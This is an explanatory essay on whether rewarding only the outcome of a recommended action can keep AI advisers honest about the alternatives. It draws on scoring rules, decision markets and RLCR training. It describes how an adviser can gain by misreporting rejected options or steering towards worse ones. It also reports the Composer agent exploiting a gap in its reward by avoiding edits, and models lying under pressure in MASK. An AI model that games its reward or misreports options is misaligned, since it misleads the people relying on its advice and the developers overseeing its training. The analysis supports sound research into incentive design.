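# Can Rewarding Only Recommended Actions Keep Models Honest About the Alternatives?

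## What would it mean for a model to be honest about the options it did not recommend?

When an AI model advises on a decision, it usually makes claims about several options, but people then try only the one it recommends. Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant about a boiler that keeps shutting down. The assistant recommends replacing the pressure sensor and says that cleaning the heat exchanger, a cheaper repair, would probably fail. The homeowner replaces the sensor and the boiler runs, so nobody cleans the heat exchanger or learns whether the claim about it was true. If the developer rewards the model for the working boiler during training, the model gets the same reward whether that claim was a considered judgement, a guess or a falsehood that made the recommendation look better.

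Researchers first encountered this problem with human experts. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give the example of a broadcaster that asks how likely each of two new television shows is to draw ten million viewers. Only one show can air in the slot, so the broadcaster never learns how many viewers the other would have drawn.

The *adviser* is the model or expert that reports on the options and recommends one. The *decision maker* receives the report and picks an option, often by a fixed *decision rule* such as "take the option with the highest reported chance of success". The option the decision maker carries out is the *chosen option*, and any other available option is a *rejected option*. A *chosen-option reward* depends only on the report and the outcome of the chosen option.

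Suppose an adviser knows that option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.25. If it reports A's probability correctly, the decision maker takes A whether the adviser honestly reports 0.25 for B or falsely reports 0.05. The difference still matters to the decision maker, because if B costs a tenth as much as A, trying B first saves money on average when its chance of success is 0.25 and loses money when it is 0.05.

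### Scoring a forecast so that the truth pays

Weather forecasters worked out how to reward honest probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could find it easier to study how different forecasts would affect their score than to study the weather, which gave them a reason to forecast something other than what they expected. Brier wanted a score without that incentive.

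A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and the outcome and returns a number. The Brier score, in the form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use for events that either happen or don't, is (q − y)². Here q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so it comes out twice as large.)

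Suppose the adviser believes that B has a 0.25 chance, and somebody does try B. If the adviser states q, it expects a loss of (1 − q)² a quarter of the time and of q² the rest of the time:

expected loss = 0.25 × (1 − q)² + 0.75 × q² = 0.1875 + (q − 0.25)²

The 0.1875 comes from the uncertainty about B itself, and no report can remove it. The other term is zero at q = 0.25 and positive everywhere else, so reporting any other number raises the adviser's expected loss. A report of 0.05 adds 0.2², or 0.04, which raises the expected loss from 0.1875 to 0.2275. This false report beats the honest one by 0.06 when B fails, which happens in three cases out of four, but it does worse by 0.34 when B succeeds, and that loss outweighs the more frequent gains.

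A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest forecast has the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y, an adviser who believed the probability was 0.25 would expect to lose 0.25 + 0.5q, and would do best to state zero.

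This requires the adviser to care only about its expected score and have no stake of its own in which option is chosen. It also requires an outcome to use as y, and a rejected option usually has none.

### Honesty, calibration and accuracy

An honest report states what the adviser believes, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. If the adviser has misread the boiler's symptoms and B's real chance is 0.6, a report of 0.25 is inaccurate but still honest. One trial of B would not show whether the report was honest or accurate, since events with a 0.25 chance happen often. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) similarly argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that taking an umbrella is not a mistake merely because it doesn't rain. They would judge the choice by the information the person had.

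Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. An adviser is calibrated if, of the events to which it gives 0.7, about 70% happen. It can be calibrated and still misreport every belief. Suppose it rejects a long series of repairs, correctly believing that half have a 0.1 chance of working and half a 0.4 chance, but reports 0.25 for all of them. A quarter of the repairs would have worked, so the reports are calibrated, even though none of them states what the adviser believed. Brier had also seen that calibrated forecasts are not necessarily useful. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19.

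Real models can also have accurate beliefs without reporting them honestly. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about a fact in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as the model's belief, and then put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something else. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it defines a model's belief about B as something an experimenter can check, namely the answer the model gives when it has no reason to misreport. However, the benchmark counts only explicit falsehoods, so an adviser that never mentioned B would pass.

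The literature uses "honesty" in more than one sense. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) it means calibrated confidence, so a model that reports 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) it is closer to a willingness to admit ignorance. *The Polite Liar* (2025) objects to relying on calibration at all, because a model can have calibrated probabilities that the user never sees while its text misleads. This objection is strong for rejected options, because the decision maker sees only the text.

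### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it computes as it goes. Its output therefore has some chance of recommending A and some chance of recommending B. These chances are *sampling probabilities*. A *stated probability* is the number the model writes down for an option.

An adviser could recommend repair A in 95 samples out of 100 and repair B in the other five, while always giving A a 0.5 chance of working and B a 0.25 chance, without contradicting itself. Its sampling probabilities describe how often it picks each repair, so they must add up to one. The chances it states for the repairs working don't have to, since both repairs might work, or neither.

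The confusion is natural because in question answering the option is itself a candidate answer, and researchers read confidence from both the model's probabilities and its statements. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four signals: the model's internal probabilities, how often an answer recurs over repeated samples, the percentage the model states, and the hedging words it uses. These signals can differ a lot. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found a persistent gap between the confidence in token probabilities and the confidence models express, which is less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. People also interpret hedging words differently. Some put "possible" close to zero percent and others close to fifty, so a remark like "would probably fail" is hard to score even after somebody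 has tried the repair.

Token probabilities are not a clean measure of belief either. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models and measured the average probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. For the same answers, the mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In another test, closer to the case of a rejected option, they supplied an answer and asked the model only for the probability that it was correct. The stated probabilities barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and they tended to favour the model's own mistakes. An honest report on an alternative may therefore contain little information about whether that alternative is correct.

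Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, acts directly on sampling probabilities, and its effect on the stated ones is a separate matter.

### Strict, indifferent and perverse incentives

The incentive to tell the truth about B is *strict* if somebody tries both options and the adviser gets a Brier score for each. Reporting 0.05 for B instead of the true probability then worsens the adviser's score by 0.04 on average, and every other false number also worsens it.

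If the decision maker takes A and scores only the forecast for A, the adviser can report anything below 0.5 for B and expect the same score. Chen and Kash's definitions allow for this *indifference*, since an expert may lie about actions that the decision maker won't take "without changing her expected score". Even a proper scoring rule can leave an expert indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that paying an expert a flat $5 whatever happens is proper, because no lie earns more than the truth.

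A model that is indifferent to what it reports about B has no incentive to lie, but its report then depends on whatever else shaped the model. That might be a general habit of honesty from other training or a habit of making recommendations sound decisive.

A *perverse* incentive rewards the adviser for misreporting, and the Brier score can create one when it covers only the chosen option. Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of success and B has a 0.25 chance. If the adviser reports both honestly, the decision maker chooses A, and the adviser's expected loss is 0.25 because a coin-flip event is the hardest to forecast. If the adviser instead reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the decision maker chooses B. This lowers the adviser's expected loss to 0.1875 but halves the decision maker's chance of success. Nobody tries A, so nothing exposes the false report.

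Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a company chooses between solar and wind power. Their expert is the last forecaster in a market that pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company picks wind, and the expert earns zero because they left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company picks solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

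A better formula can remove the perverse cases, but Othman and Sandholm proved that no formula makes the incentive strict when the decision maker never chooses at random.

### What the developer gets to see

Which of these incentives a model faces depends first on what its developer can observe.

With an *answer key*, usually for mathematics problems with known solutions, the developer can grade every option, including those the model passed over. In practice, most training grades only the answer the model gave. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe the standard reward as 1 if that answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, which rewards a lucky guess as much as knowledge. They added a Brier score for the model's stated confidence in its answer. On a set of multi-step factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03,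 while accuracy barely changed (from 63.0% to 62.1%). But that confidence covers only the answer the model gave. They note that scoring all possible answers is generally impractical when the set is very large.

Often there is no answer key, and the developer sees only the outcome of the chosen option. *OLIVIA* (2026), which studies agents that learn while in use, describes the textbook form of this problem, the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a situation, takes an action and receives a reward for that action alone. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives an everyday example. Someone routes a message to one unit of an organisation and finds out whether that unit was right, but if it was wrong, they don't find out which unit would have been right.

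Commercial systems already learn this way. Cursor's code editor suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model should show it when p is above 0.25. The model never has to state p, and the reward carries no information about suggestions it withheld.

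Part of the reward for Composer, the same company's coding agent, came from the edits it made. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have collapsed if this had continued, so they changed the reward. Composer had learned to exploit a gap in its reward, though it did so by avoiding edits rather than by giving a false report about an alternative.

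The remaining kind of feedback is a *rater's judgement of the whole text*. Developers use it for tasks without a single correct answer, and the rater is often another language model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes how the reward is usually calculated. The judge decides whether the response meets each item on a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. Here a remark about B does affect the reward, through how it reads to the judge. On a criterion such as "explains why the alternatives are worse", a response might score higher for saying "B has almost no chance" than for saying "B works one time in four". A judge that knew about boilers could mark down the first claim because it is false. But according to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), such judges often only read the responses, without tools to check the claims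 in them. The reward can then be higher for the true claim, higher for the false one, or the same for both, depending on what the judge knows.

Models that act in the world mostly get feedback through outcomes and ratings, because the options they rejected are hard to test. Once a boiler has a new sensor, no one can test the other repair on it in its original state, and a second trial costs money even where it is possible. Simulation can replay a situation with a different choice, but Jackson and colleagues found the user much harder to simulate than the computer, so they train on real use. They also expect agents to take on longer tasks and to get less frequent feedback, each time on a complete result. An agent that works for hours rejects many options along the way, and a verdict on the finished work doesn't test what the agent said about them.

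## Can rewards on the chosen option make honesty about the others the best policy?

No reward based only on the chosen option can give an adviser a strict incentive to be honest about the rejected ones. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave a short proof of this in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010).

Take two advisers who agree that A has a 0.5 chance of success but disagree about B. One believes B's chance is 0.25 and the other believes it is 0.05. The decision maker takes the option with the higher reported chance, so an honest report from either adviser leads to A. After that, the adviser's reward depends only on its report and on whether A works. Each report therefore amounts to a bet on A, with one payment if A succeeds and another if it fails. Suppose that reporting 0.25 for B brings payments of w and f, and that reporting 0.05 brings w′ and f′. The first adviser strictly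 prefers honesty only if

0.5w + 0.5f > 0.5w′ + 0.5f′

and the second only if

0.5w′ + 0.5f′ > 0.5w + 0.5f

These can't both hold, because the advisers give A the same chance and therefore agree on the value of each bet. Their disagreement about B doesn't affect that value. The best a designer can do is make the two bets equally valuable, which leaves both advisers indifferent between them.

The proof holds for any deterministic rule, not just "take the higher number." Such a rule sorts infinitely many possible reports into a few choices, so there will always be two advisers who agree about the option it picks and disagree about another. The proof also holds for any reward formula, even one that uses every word of the report.

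The proof assumes a single adviser, a decision maker who never picks at random, and no information about what B would have done. Its conclusion can fail if the decision maker can compare the adviser's report with a second adviser's, or sometimes takes B and sees the outcome. Randomising among only some of the options mostly doesn't help. Chen and colleagues found that experts "have no incentive to be accurate on actions that are never tested", and that with a single expert the exceptions are too rare to be of much practical use.

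### Why rewarding the statement itself doesn't help

A developer might try to avoid the problem by making the reward depend on what the adviser writes about B, even though nobody will test it. For example, a developer who worries that advisers dismiss alternatives too quickly might add a bonus of 0.1 times the probability stated for B. An adviser who believes the probability is 0.25 gets a bonus of 0.025 for reporting it honestly, but 0.049 for writing 0.49, and the decision maker still takes A.

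Another theorem in Othman and Sandholm's paper covers every scheme of this sort. Suppose that for advisers who believe A's chance is 0.5, one statement about B brings a higher expected reward than another. An adviser who believes the statement with the lower reward then gains by making the other one. The designer can choose which statement earns the most, and so which advisers lie, but can't tie the reward to beliefs that don't affect the outcome. For no adviser to gain by lying, the expected reward must be the same whatever the adviser says about the rejected options.

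The same gap lets an adviser mislead by leaving things out. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, study an adviser that decides how finely to describe the possible outcomes. Their example is a choice between keeping an old software system and deploying a new one. The decision maker values the outcomes "exceeds target", "meets target", "minor failure" and "major failure" at 10, 9, 5 and 0. The adviser knows these probabilities:

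| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| New system | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A decision maker who sees all four columns values the old system at 7.60 and the new one at 7.45, and so keeps the old one. Suppose instead that the adviser merges the two kinds of failure and accurately reports a 30% chance of failure for the old system and 25% for the new one. The decision maker, who assumes that a failure is equally likely to be minor or major, now values the old system at 7.10 and the new one at about 7.83, and deploys the new one.

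Hudson and his co-authors prove that no score can give a single adviser a strict incentive to include whatever detail the decision depends on. Sometimes the crudest description is all the decision maker needs, so it must then earn the top score. But an adviser can give the same description when it leaves out a decisive detail, and the decision maker can't tell the two cases apart. The result holds even when the score also uses the outcome of the chosen option.

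### How little pressure it takes

An indifferent adviser has no reason to resist any other influence on its report, however slight.

Suppose a rater slightly prefers confident dismissals and adds 0.01 × (1 − q) to the reward, where q is the probability stated for B. An adviser who believes the probability is 0.25 can gain at most 0.0025 from this bonus by understating it. If somebody tries both options and scores both forecasts with the Brier score, the adviser's best report for B is 0.245, which is very close to its belief. If only the forecast for A is scored, the same bonus makes zero the best report, because the adviser loses nothing for an inaccurate forecast about B.

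Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a general condition for how much pressure honest advice can withstand. The paper deals with paid advice in ordinary language, which a model might write and another model might evaluate. A lie is sure to stay unprofitable if

m > D + 2Lε

Here m is what the adviser would lose by lying under an evaluator it can't influence, and D is what it gains if the lie changes the decision in a direction it likes. The last term accounts for flaws in the evaluation. L measures how strongly the payment depends on the evaluator's verdict, and ε is the largest gap between the actual verdict probabilities and those of an independent evaluator. If payments run from 0 to 1 and the gap is one percentage point, the flaws can shift the comparison between honesty and lying by up to 0.02, so a lie that loses the adviser 0.04 stays unprofitable. For a lie about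 a rejected option, m is zero, so the condition can't hold even if the adviser has no stake in the decision and the evaluator is perfect.

That doesn't prove the adviser will lie, because the condition is sufficient for honesty but not necessary. But Della Penna shows that the 2Lε can't be improved in general. Half of it comes from advisers influencing their own evaluation, and half from advisers pandering to a bias the evaluator already had. For example, a rater might wrongly believe that cleaning a heat exchanger never fixes a boiler. An adviser can benefit from that bias without persuading anyone.

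Larger rewards don't help here. Della Penna notes that they can outweigh a fixed outside interest but can't overcome a flaw in the evaluator, because the gain from exploiting the flaw grows with the reward. That analysis, however, applies to claims that somebody eventually checks. If the developer multiplies the reward for A's outcome by ten, the penalty for a false report about B is still zero.

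An adviser may also care about the decision itself, as an assistant supplied by a company that sells pressure sensors might. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that such an expert has "a clear incentive" to misreport unless a scoring rule counteracts it. His remedy is to compensate the expert for whatever it loses when an honest forecast leads to a decision it dislikes. But his model covers forecasts of things, like next month's weather, that the decision doesn't affect and the decision maker will observe regardless. A decision maker who rejects a repair never observes how it would have turned out.

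### Talking down the better option

So far the adviser has lied about an option that the decision maker was going to reject anyway. It can also gain by lying to get the better option rejected, as the earlier calculation with the Brier score showed.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, A again succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. They score the forecast for the chosen option with a logarithmic rule, where higher scores are better. Their figures match a score of one plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to the actual outcome. If the adviser is honest about both options, the decision maker takes A. The adviser then scores 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70, whether A succeeds or fails, because it gave each outcome a probability of 0.5.

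Now let the adviser report 0.2 for A and the true 0.25 for B. The decision maker takes B, and the adviser's expected score is

0.25 × (1 + log 0.25) + 0.75 × (1 + log 0.75) ≈ 0.76

The adviser has gained 0.06. It receives no penalty for the false number for A, because the lie causes A to be rejected and nobody scores rejected options.

By understating the other options' chances, the adviser can get the decision maker to take almost any option it likes, and then give an honest forecast for that one. It will therefore steer towards the option where an honest forecast has the highest expected score. A different formula could make that the option most likely to succeed only if the expected score of an honest forecast rises with the chance of success.

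Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule works. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so a forecast of 0.25 followed by success earns as much as a forecast of 0.75 followed by failure. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric.

The proof starts with a forecast of 0.5. Under a symmetric rule, this forecast gets the same score, c, whether the option succeeds or fails, so its expected score is c whatever the adviser believes. If the adviser believes the chance is 0.25, a strictly proper rule gives an honest forecast a higher expected score than a forecast of 0.5, and so higher than c. The same is true of every other probability except 0.5 itself. So if the best option has a 0.5 chance of success and a worse one has a chance between zero and 0.5, the adviser does better by understating the best option's chance so that the worse one is chosen. If the rule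 were not strictly proper for the chosen option, the adviser would have no strict incentive to be honest about that option either.

The incentive is perverse only in some cases. With the Brier score, an honest adviser's expected loss is p(1 − p), where p is the chosen option's chance of success. If one repair works with probability 0.9 and another with 0.8, the expected losses are 0.09 and 0.16, so the adviser does best when the decision maker picks the better repair. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.2, the losses are 0.24 and 0.16, and the adviser gains by steering the decision maker towards the worse one. The expected loss is lowest for the option whose chance of success is furthest from one half, which makes the score safe when every option is likely to work but dangerous for hard problems, where most of the available options would probably fail.

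Rules that treat success and failure differently can correct the recommendation, but by Othman and Sandholm's first theorem they still leave the adviser indifferent about the rejected options. Symmetric rules, however, can reward accuracy without anyone first deciding how good each outcome is, as Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules*. That decision is easy for a boiler that either runs or doesn't, but much harder for a policy with many mixed effects.

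### The pull towards predictable options

The same incentive even favours options that are certain to fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* describes an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The decision maker pays the expert by a quadratic score, a version of Brier's in which higher is better. The best action leads to one of m outcomes with equal probability, and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. An honest forecast has an expected score of 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one. With ten outcomes, the expert expects to earn ten times as much by recommending the action it knows to be bad.

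Polishing the boiler's casing is also an option like this, since the adviser knows it won't repair the boiler. If the adviser gives polishing a 0.01 chance of success and every real repair zero, a decision maker who picks the option with the highest reported chance will polish the casing. The adviser's Brier loss is then 0.0001, compared with an expected loss of 0.25 for an honest report that leads to repair A. A homeowner would see through this lie, but the adviser has the same incentive to lie about two repairs that a layperson can't tell apart, and that lie would be hard to spot.

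If a developer rewards only the repair's success and doesn't score the forecast, this incentive doesn't arise, because the adviser gains only when the repair works. But the adviser then has no reason to state any probability accurately, even for the repair it recommends.

A trained model might not act on the incentive, because most prediction training uses past events, which a forecast can't change. Hudson lists ways a model might still come to make predictions that steer events. It might search for the prediction with the best expected score. Developers might keep the models with the best records, and so favour those that had made their own forecasts come true. Or a model trained on historical data might learn to pursue accuracy in general, and then be used where it knows its forecasts can affect events. These are possibilities, not observations of deployed systems, but none requires developers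 to reward steering on purpose.

### Markets in which untaken options don't count

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999. Traders forecast what would happen under each option, the decision maker acts on the forecasts, and the market voids bets on the options not taken. Hanson's *Policy Markets* illustrates this with bets on whether the United States would go to war if Clinton won the election. If he lost, the bets would be called off. In a more recent example, from the blogger Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Tesla's board runs two markets in the company's future share price. Bets in one count only if the board fires Elon Musk, and bets in the other only if it keeps him.

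Voiding can distort prices when news arrives between the trading and the decision, even though it seems fair because nobody wins or loses money on a claim that can't be checked. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses a two-coin experiment that Bolton Bailey ran with real traders. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A day before trading closes, the organiser reveals which kind B is. Whichever coin has the higher price at the close gets flipped. Each contract on that coin pays a dollar if it lands heads, and traders in the other coin get their money back.

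A is the better coin before the reveal, yet traders bid B far above it. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, A gets flipped and the bets on B are refunded. If B turns out to be the heads coin, B gets flipped and a contract on it pays a dollar. Such a contract therefore almost never loses, and its price approaches a dollar although B's chance of heads is 59%. This happens even if traders report honestly, because they are pricing B's chance of heads given that B gets flipped, which isn't the chance the decision maker wants to know. To prevent this, Hanson suggests holding the market just before the decision, so that no news can come in between, and letting people who know what the decision maker knows trade in it.

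Even with good timing, traders can still have a reason to lie. As far as Oesterheld and Conitzer know, Othman and Sandholm were the first to point out this problem with Hanson's markets. In the solar and wind example from Chen and colleagues, the last trader earned nothing by correcting the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3, but under the market's scoring rule could expect to earn 2/9 by also claiming that wind had no chance of profit.

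The market pays each trader the score of their new forecast minus the score of the previous one. The quadratic score is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities given to profit and loss. If the company invests in solar, the two forecasts for solar score as follows.

| Forecast for solar | Score if solar profits | Score if solar loses | Expected score, by the trader's belief |
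|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (current) | 7/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 |
| 1/3 (the trader's) | 1/9 | 7/9 | 5/9 |

Correcting the solar forecast is therefore worth 2/9 to the trader, but only if the company invests in solar. If the trader is honest about wind, the company picks wind and the market voids the solar correction. Lying about wind leads the company to pick solar, so the correction counts and the market voids the trader's wind trade.

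The company loses little here, since its chance of profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3. The bigger problem is that the market penalises the trader for revealing that solar is worse than it looks, which is the information the company was missing.

Chen, Kash and colleagues give a second example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, this time with a trader who has good news. A manager is choosing between two developers, and the market gives them a 60% and an 80% chance of finishing a project on time. A trader believes the first developer's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about the second. An honest report still leaves the second developer ahead, so the manager hires that one and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead pushes the second developer's forecast below 70%, the manager hires the first, and the trader is paid for correcting the first developer's forecast. Under the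 quadratic score from the energy example, that payment would be only 0.02, but this is still more than the trader would earn by reporting honestly.

In these examples, the market pays the trader for improving the forecast, so the trader wants the decision maker to take the option whose current forecast is most wrong. The lone adviser, by contrast, was looking for a predictable option.

### Exaggerating a poor option

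Both of those traders talked down a good option. Othman and Sandholm also proved that a trader can profit from a worse decision by exaggerating the chances of a bad option. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which reviews the work on such markets, describes this trader as having no stake in the decision and knowing the true probabilities.

The running example can show why. Suppose the market correctly gives A a 0.5 chance but gives B 0.8, when B's true chance is 0.25. An honest trader would lower B to 0.25. The decision maker would then take A, the market would void the correction, and the trader would earn nothing for having prevented a bad decision. So the trader lowers B only to 0.51. B stays on top and the decision maker takes it. The trader has moved the forecast towards the truth and gets paid for that. With the Brier score, the expected payment is

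(0.8 − 0.25)² − (0.51 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.23

The forecast is more accurate than before, and the decision is as bad as if the trader had stayed at home.

The same holds under any strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event, not just the Brier score, because moving a forecast part of the way towards the truth raises its expected score. The trader can therefore profit from a partial correction whenever the market overrates a bad option enough to rank it first. An asymmetric rule that would make a lone adviser recommend the best option doesn't help, because the honest trader's correction to B is still void.

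A more complicated decision rule does not help either, unless it gives every option some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues extended the impossibility result from deterministic markets to any market whose rule can give an option zero probability. Their proof resembles the one about the two advisers. Two traders differ only in their beliefs about an option that the decision maker will certainly not take, so any given report has the same expected payment for both, and no payment rule can make both strictly prefer to report the truth.

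Real markets may be less fragile than the ones in these examples, which all assume that the manipulator trades last. If somebody else can trade after the false claim about wind, they can restore the wind forecast from zero to 2/5. The company then invests in wind, and the second trader expects to earn 0.32 for the correction. The first trader, who would have lost nothing by trading last, now expects to lose the same 0.32 for moving the wind forecast away from the truth, and the market voids the profit on solar.

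In an experiment reported in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel found that traders manipulated prices only when they were alone in the market, could move prices far enough, and knew or had strong reason to think that the decision would follow the prices. The researchers contrast this finding with the theoretical results, and it is reassuring for markets with many participants. It is less reassuring for a person who asks one model for advice and follows it, since that model is in the position of the lone trader.

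## What can a single model be rewarded for reporting honestly?

A developer can give a single adviser a strict incentive to recommend the best option and to state that option's chance of success honestly, even if nobody ever learns how the other options would have turned out. Othman and Sandholm, who proved that symmetric scoring rules can't do this, also gave an asymmetric rule that can. An adviser who states the probability q for the chosen option earns

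- 1 − (1 − q)² if the option succeeds
- −q² if it fails

If the adviser believes the chance is p, its expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is the usual cost of a false forecast, and it disappears when q equals p. An honest adviser therefore expects p², which rises with the chosen option's chance of success. The Brier score has no such property, as the running example shows. (Its sign is reversed here, so that higher is better.)

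| Expected reward for an honest forecast | Decision maker takes A (0.5) | Decision maker takes B (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, sign reversed | −0.25 | −0.1875 |
| Asymmetric rule | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Under the Brier score, the adviser gained by understating A's chance so that the decision maker took B. Under the asymmetric rule, the same lie lowers its reward by 0.1875. Overstating B's chance doesn't help either, because the decision maker would choose B over an honestly reported A only if the adviser put B's chance above 0.5, and the expected reward for that report is below zero.

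The adviser is still indifferent about what it says of B, as the impossibility theorem requires.

### Selling the adviser shares

If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a single formula covers both payments:

2q × y − q²

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret this kind of reward as a sale of shares in the decision maker's project. The adviser buys 2q shares for a total price of q², and each share pays 1 if the chosen option succeeds. The marginal price per share starts at zero and rises steadily as the adviser buys more, reaching 0.25 after half a share and 0.5 after a whole one.

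If the adviser recommends A, it thinks each share is worth 0.5, so it buys one share and stops. It pays 0.25 in total and expects 0.5 back, a gain of 0.25. If it recommends B, it buys half a share for 0.0625 and expects 0.125 back, a gain of only 0.0625. The price at which the adviser stops buying shows what it thinks the chosen option is worth, and owning shares gives it a reason to recommend the option that makes those shares most valuable.

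Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from some edge cases, every reward that makes honest advice the best policy amounts to giving or selling the adviser such shares. In general, a share pays in proportion to the decision maker's *utility*, a number that measures how good the outcome is for them. The simplest version, giving the adviser a fixed share for free, is enough to elicit the best recommendation, but it gives the adviser no reason to state what the recommended option is worth. Selling the adviser more shares at rising prices gives it a reason to state that value.

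The adviser must never hold a negative number of shares. An adviser with a short position would profit if the project failed, and so would recommend the worst option.

The shares also have to pay out no matter what the decision maker does. Suppose the homeowner calls a technician unless the adviser gives some repair at least a 0.6 chance of success, and the adviser earns nothing if the technician comes. An honest report of 0.5 for A then earns zero, while a false report of 0.6 earns an expected 0.25 − 0.01, or 0.24. The problem goes away if the technician counts as one of the options, because an adviser who believes the technician has a 0.8 chance of success then expects to earn 0.64 by reporting it.

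### The chance of a particular harm

When an option can only succeed or fail, its chance of success is all there is to know about its outcome. Most decisions have more possible outcomes than that. Suppose a repair can fix the boiler, which is worth 10 to the homeowner, change nothing (5) or damage the boiler (0). The adviser has found the best repair and could describe it in either of these ways:

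| | Fixes it | Changes nothing | Damages it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 5.5 |
| False forecast | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 5.5 |

According to a theorem by Oesterheld and Conitzer, a proper reward, meaning one that makes honest advice the best policy, can strictly elicit the best option and its expected utility, but nothing else about its outcomes. Two forecasts that give that option the same expected utility therefore earn the same expected reward, so the adviser has no incentive to reveal that the chance of damage is 40% rather than 1%.

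The proof has two steps. First, any two options with an expected utility of 5.5 must bring an honest adviser the same expected reward, V. If one brought more, the adviser would still earn more by recommending it even if the other were slightly better for the homeowner, with an expected utility of, say, 5.51.

Next, the false forecast is equivalent to a mixture in which the outcome has a 2% chance of following the honest forecast and a 98% chance of following some third forecast, which also has an expected utility of 5.5. If the false forecast were true, an adviser who reported it would expect V, which is the weighted average of what the report would earn in the two parts of the mixture. The report can't earn more than V in either part, because an honest report would earn V there and, under a proper reward, a false report never has a higher expected reward than an honest one. Since the average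 is V, the report must earn exactly V in both parts. The false forecast therefore earns V even when the honest forecast is the true one.

The homeowner could get an honest figure for damage by making damage the only thing that counts. But the adviser would then recommend whatever was least likely to cause damage, such as polishing the casing.

Forecasts of things the decision doesn't affect are an exception. If the homeowner will read the pressure gauge before choosing a repair, an ordinary Brier score can reward the adviser for predicting the reading, because the advice can't change it.

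### The same rule in language-model training

The reward that Damani and colleagues used to train language models in 2025 is Othman and Sandholm's rule. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is a point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss on the stated confidence q:

y − (q − y)²

A correct answer (y = 1) earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one (y = 0) earns −q², as above. The answer takes the place of the chosen option.

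Damani and colleagues considered the worry that a model would give answers it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence and collect a perfect calibration score. They proved that their reward doesn't create that incentive. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the chance p that the answer is correct. The point for correctness doesn't depend on q, so the Brier score alone determines the best confidence. With honest confidence, the model expects p from the point for correctness and loses p(1 − p) to the Brier score. Its expected reward is therefore p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

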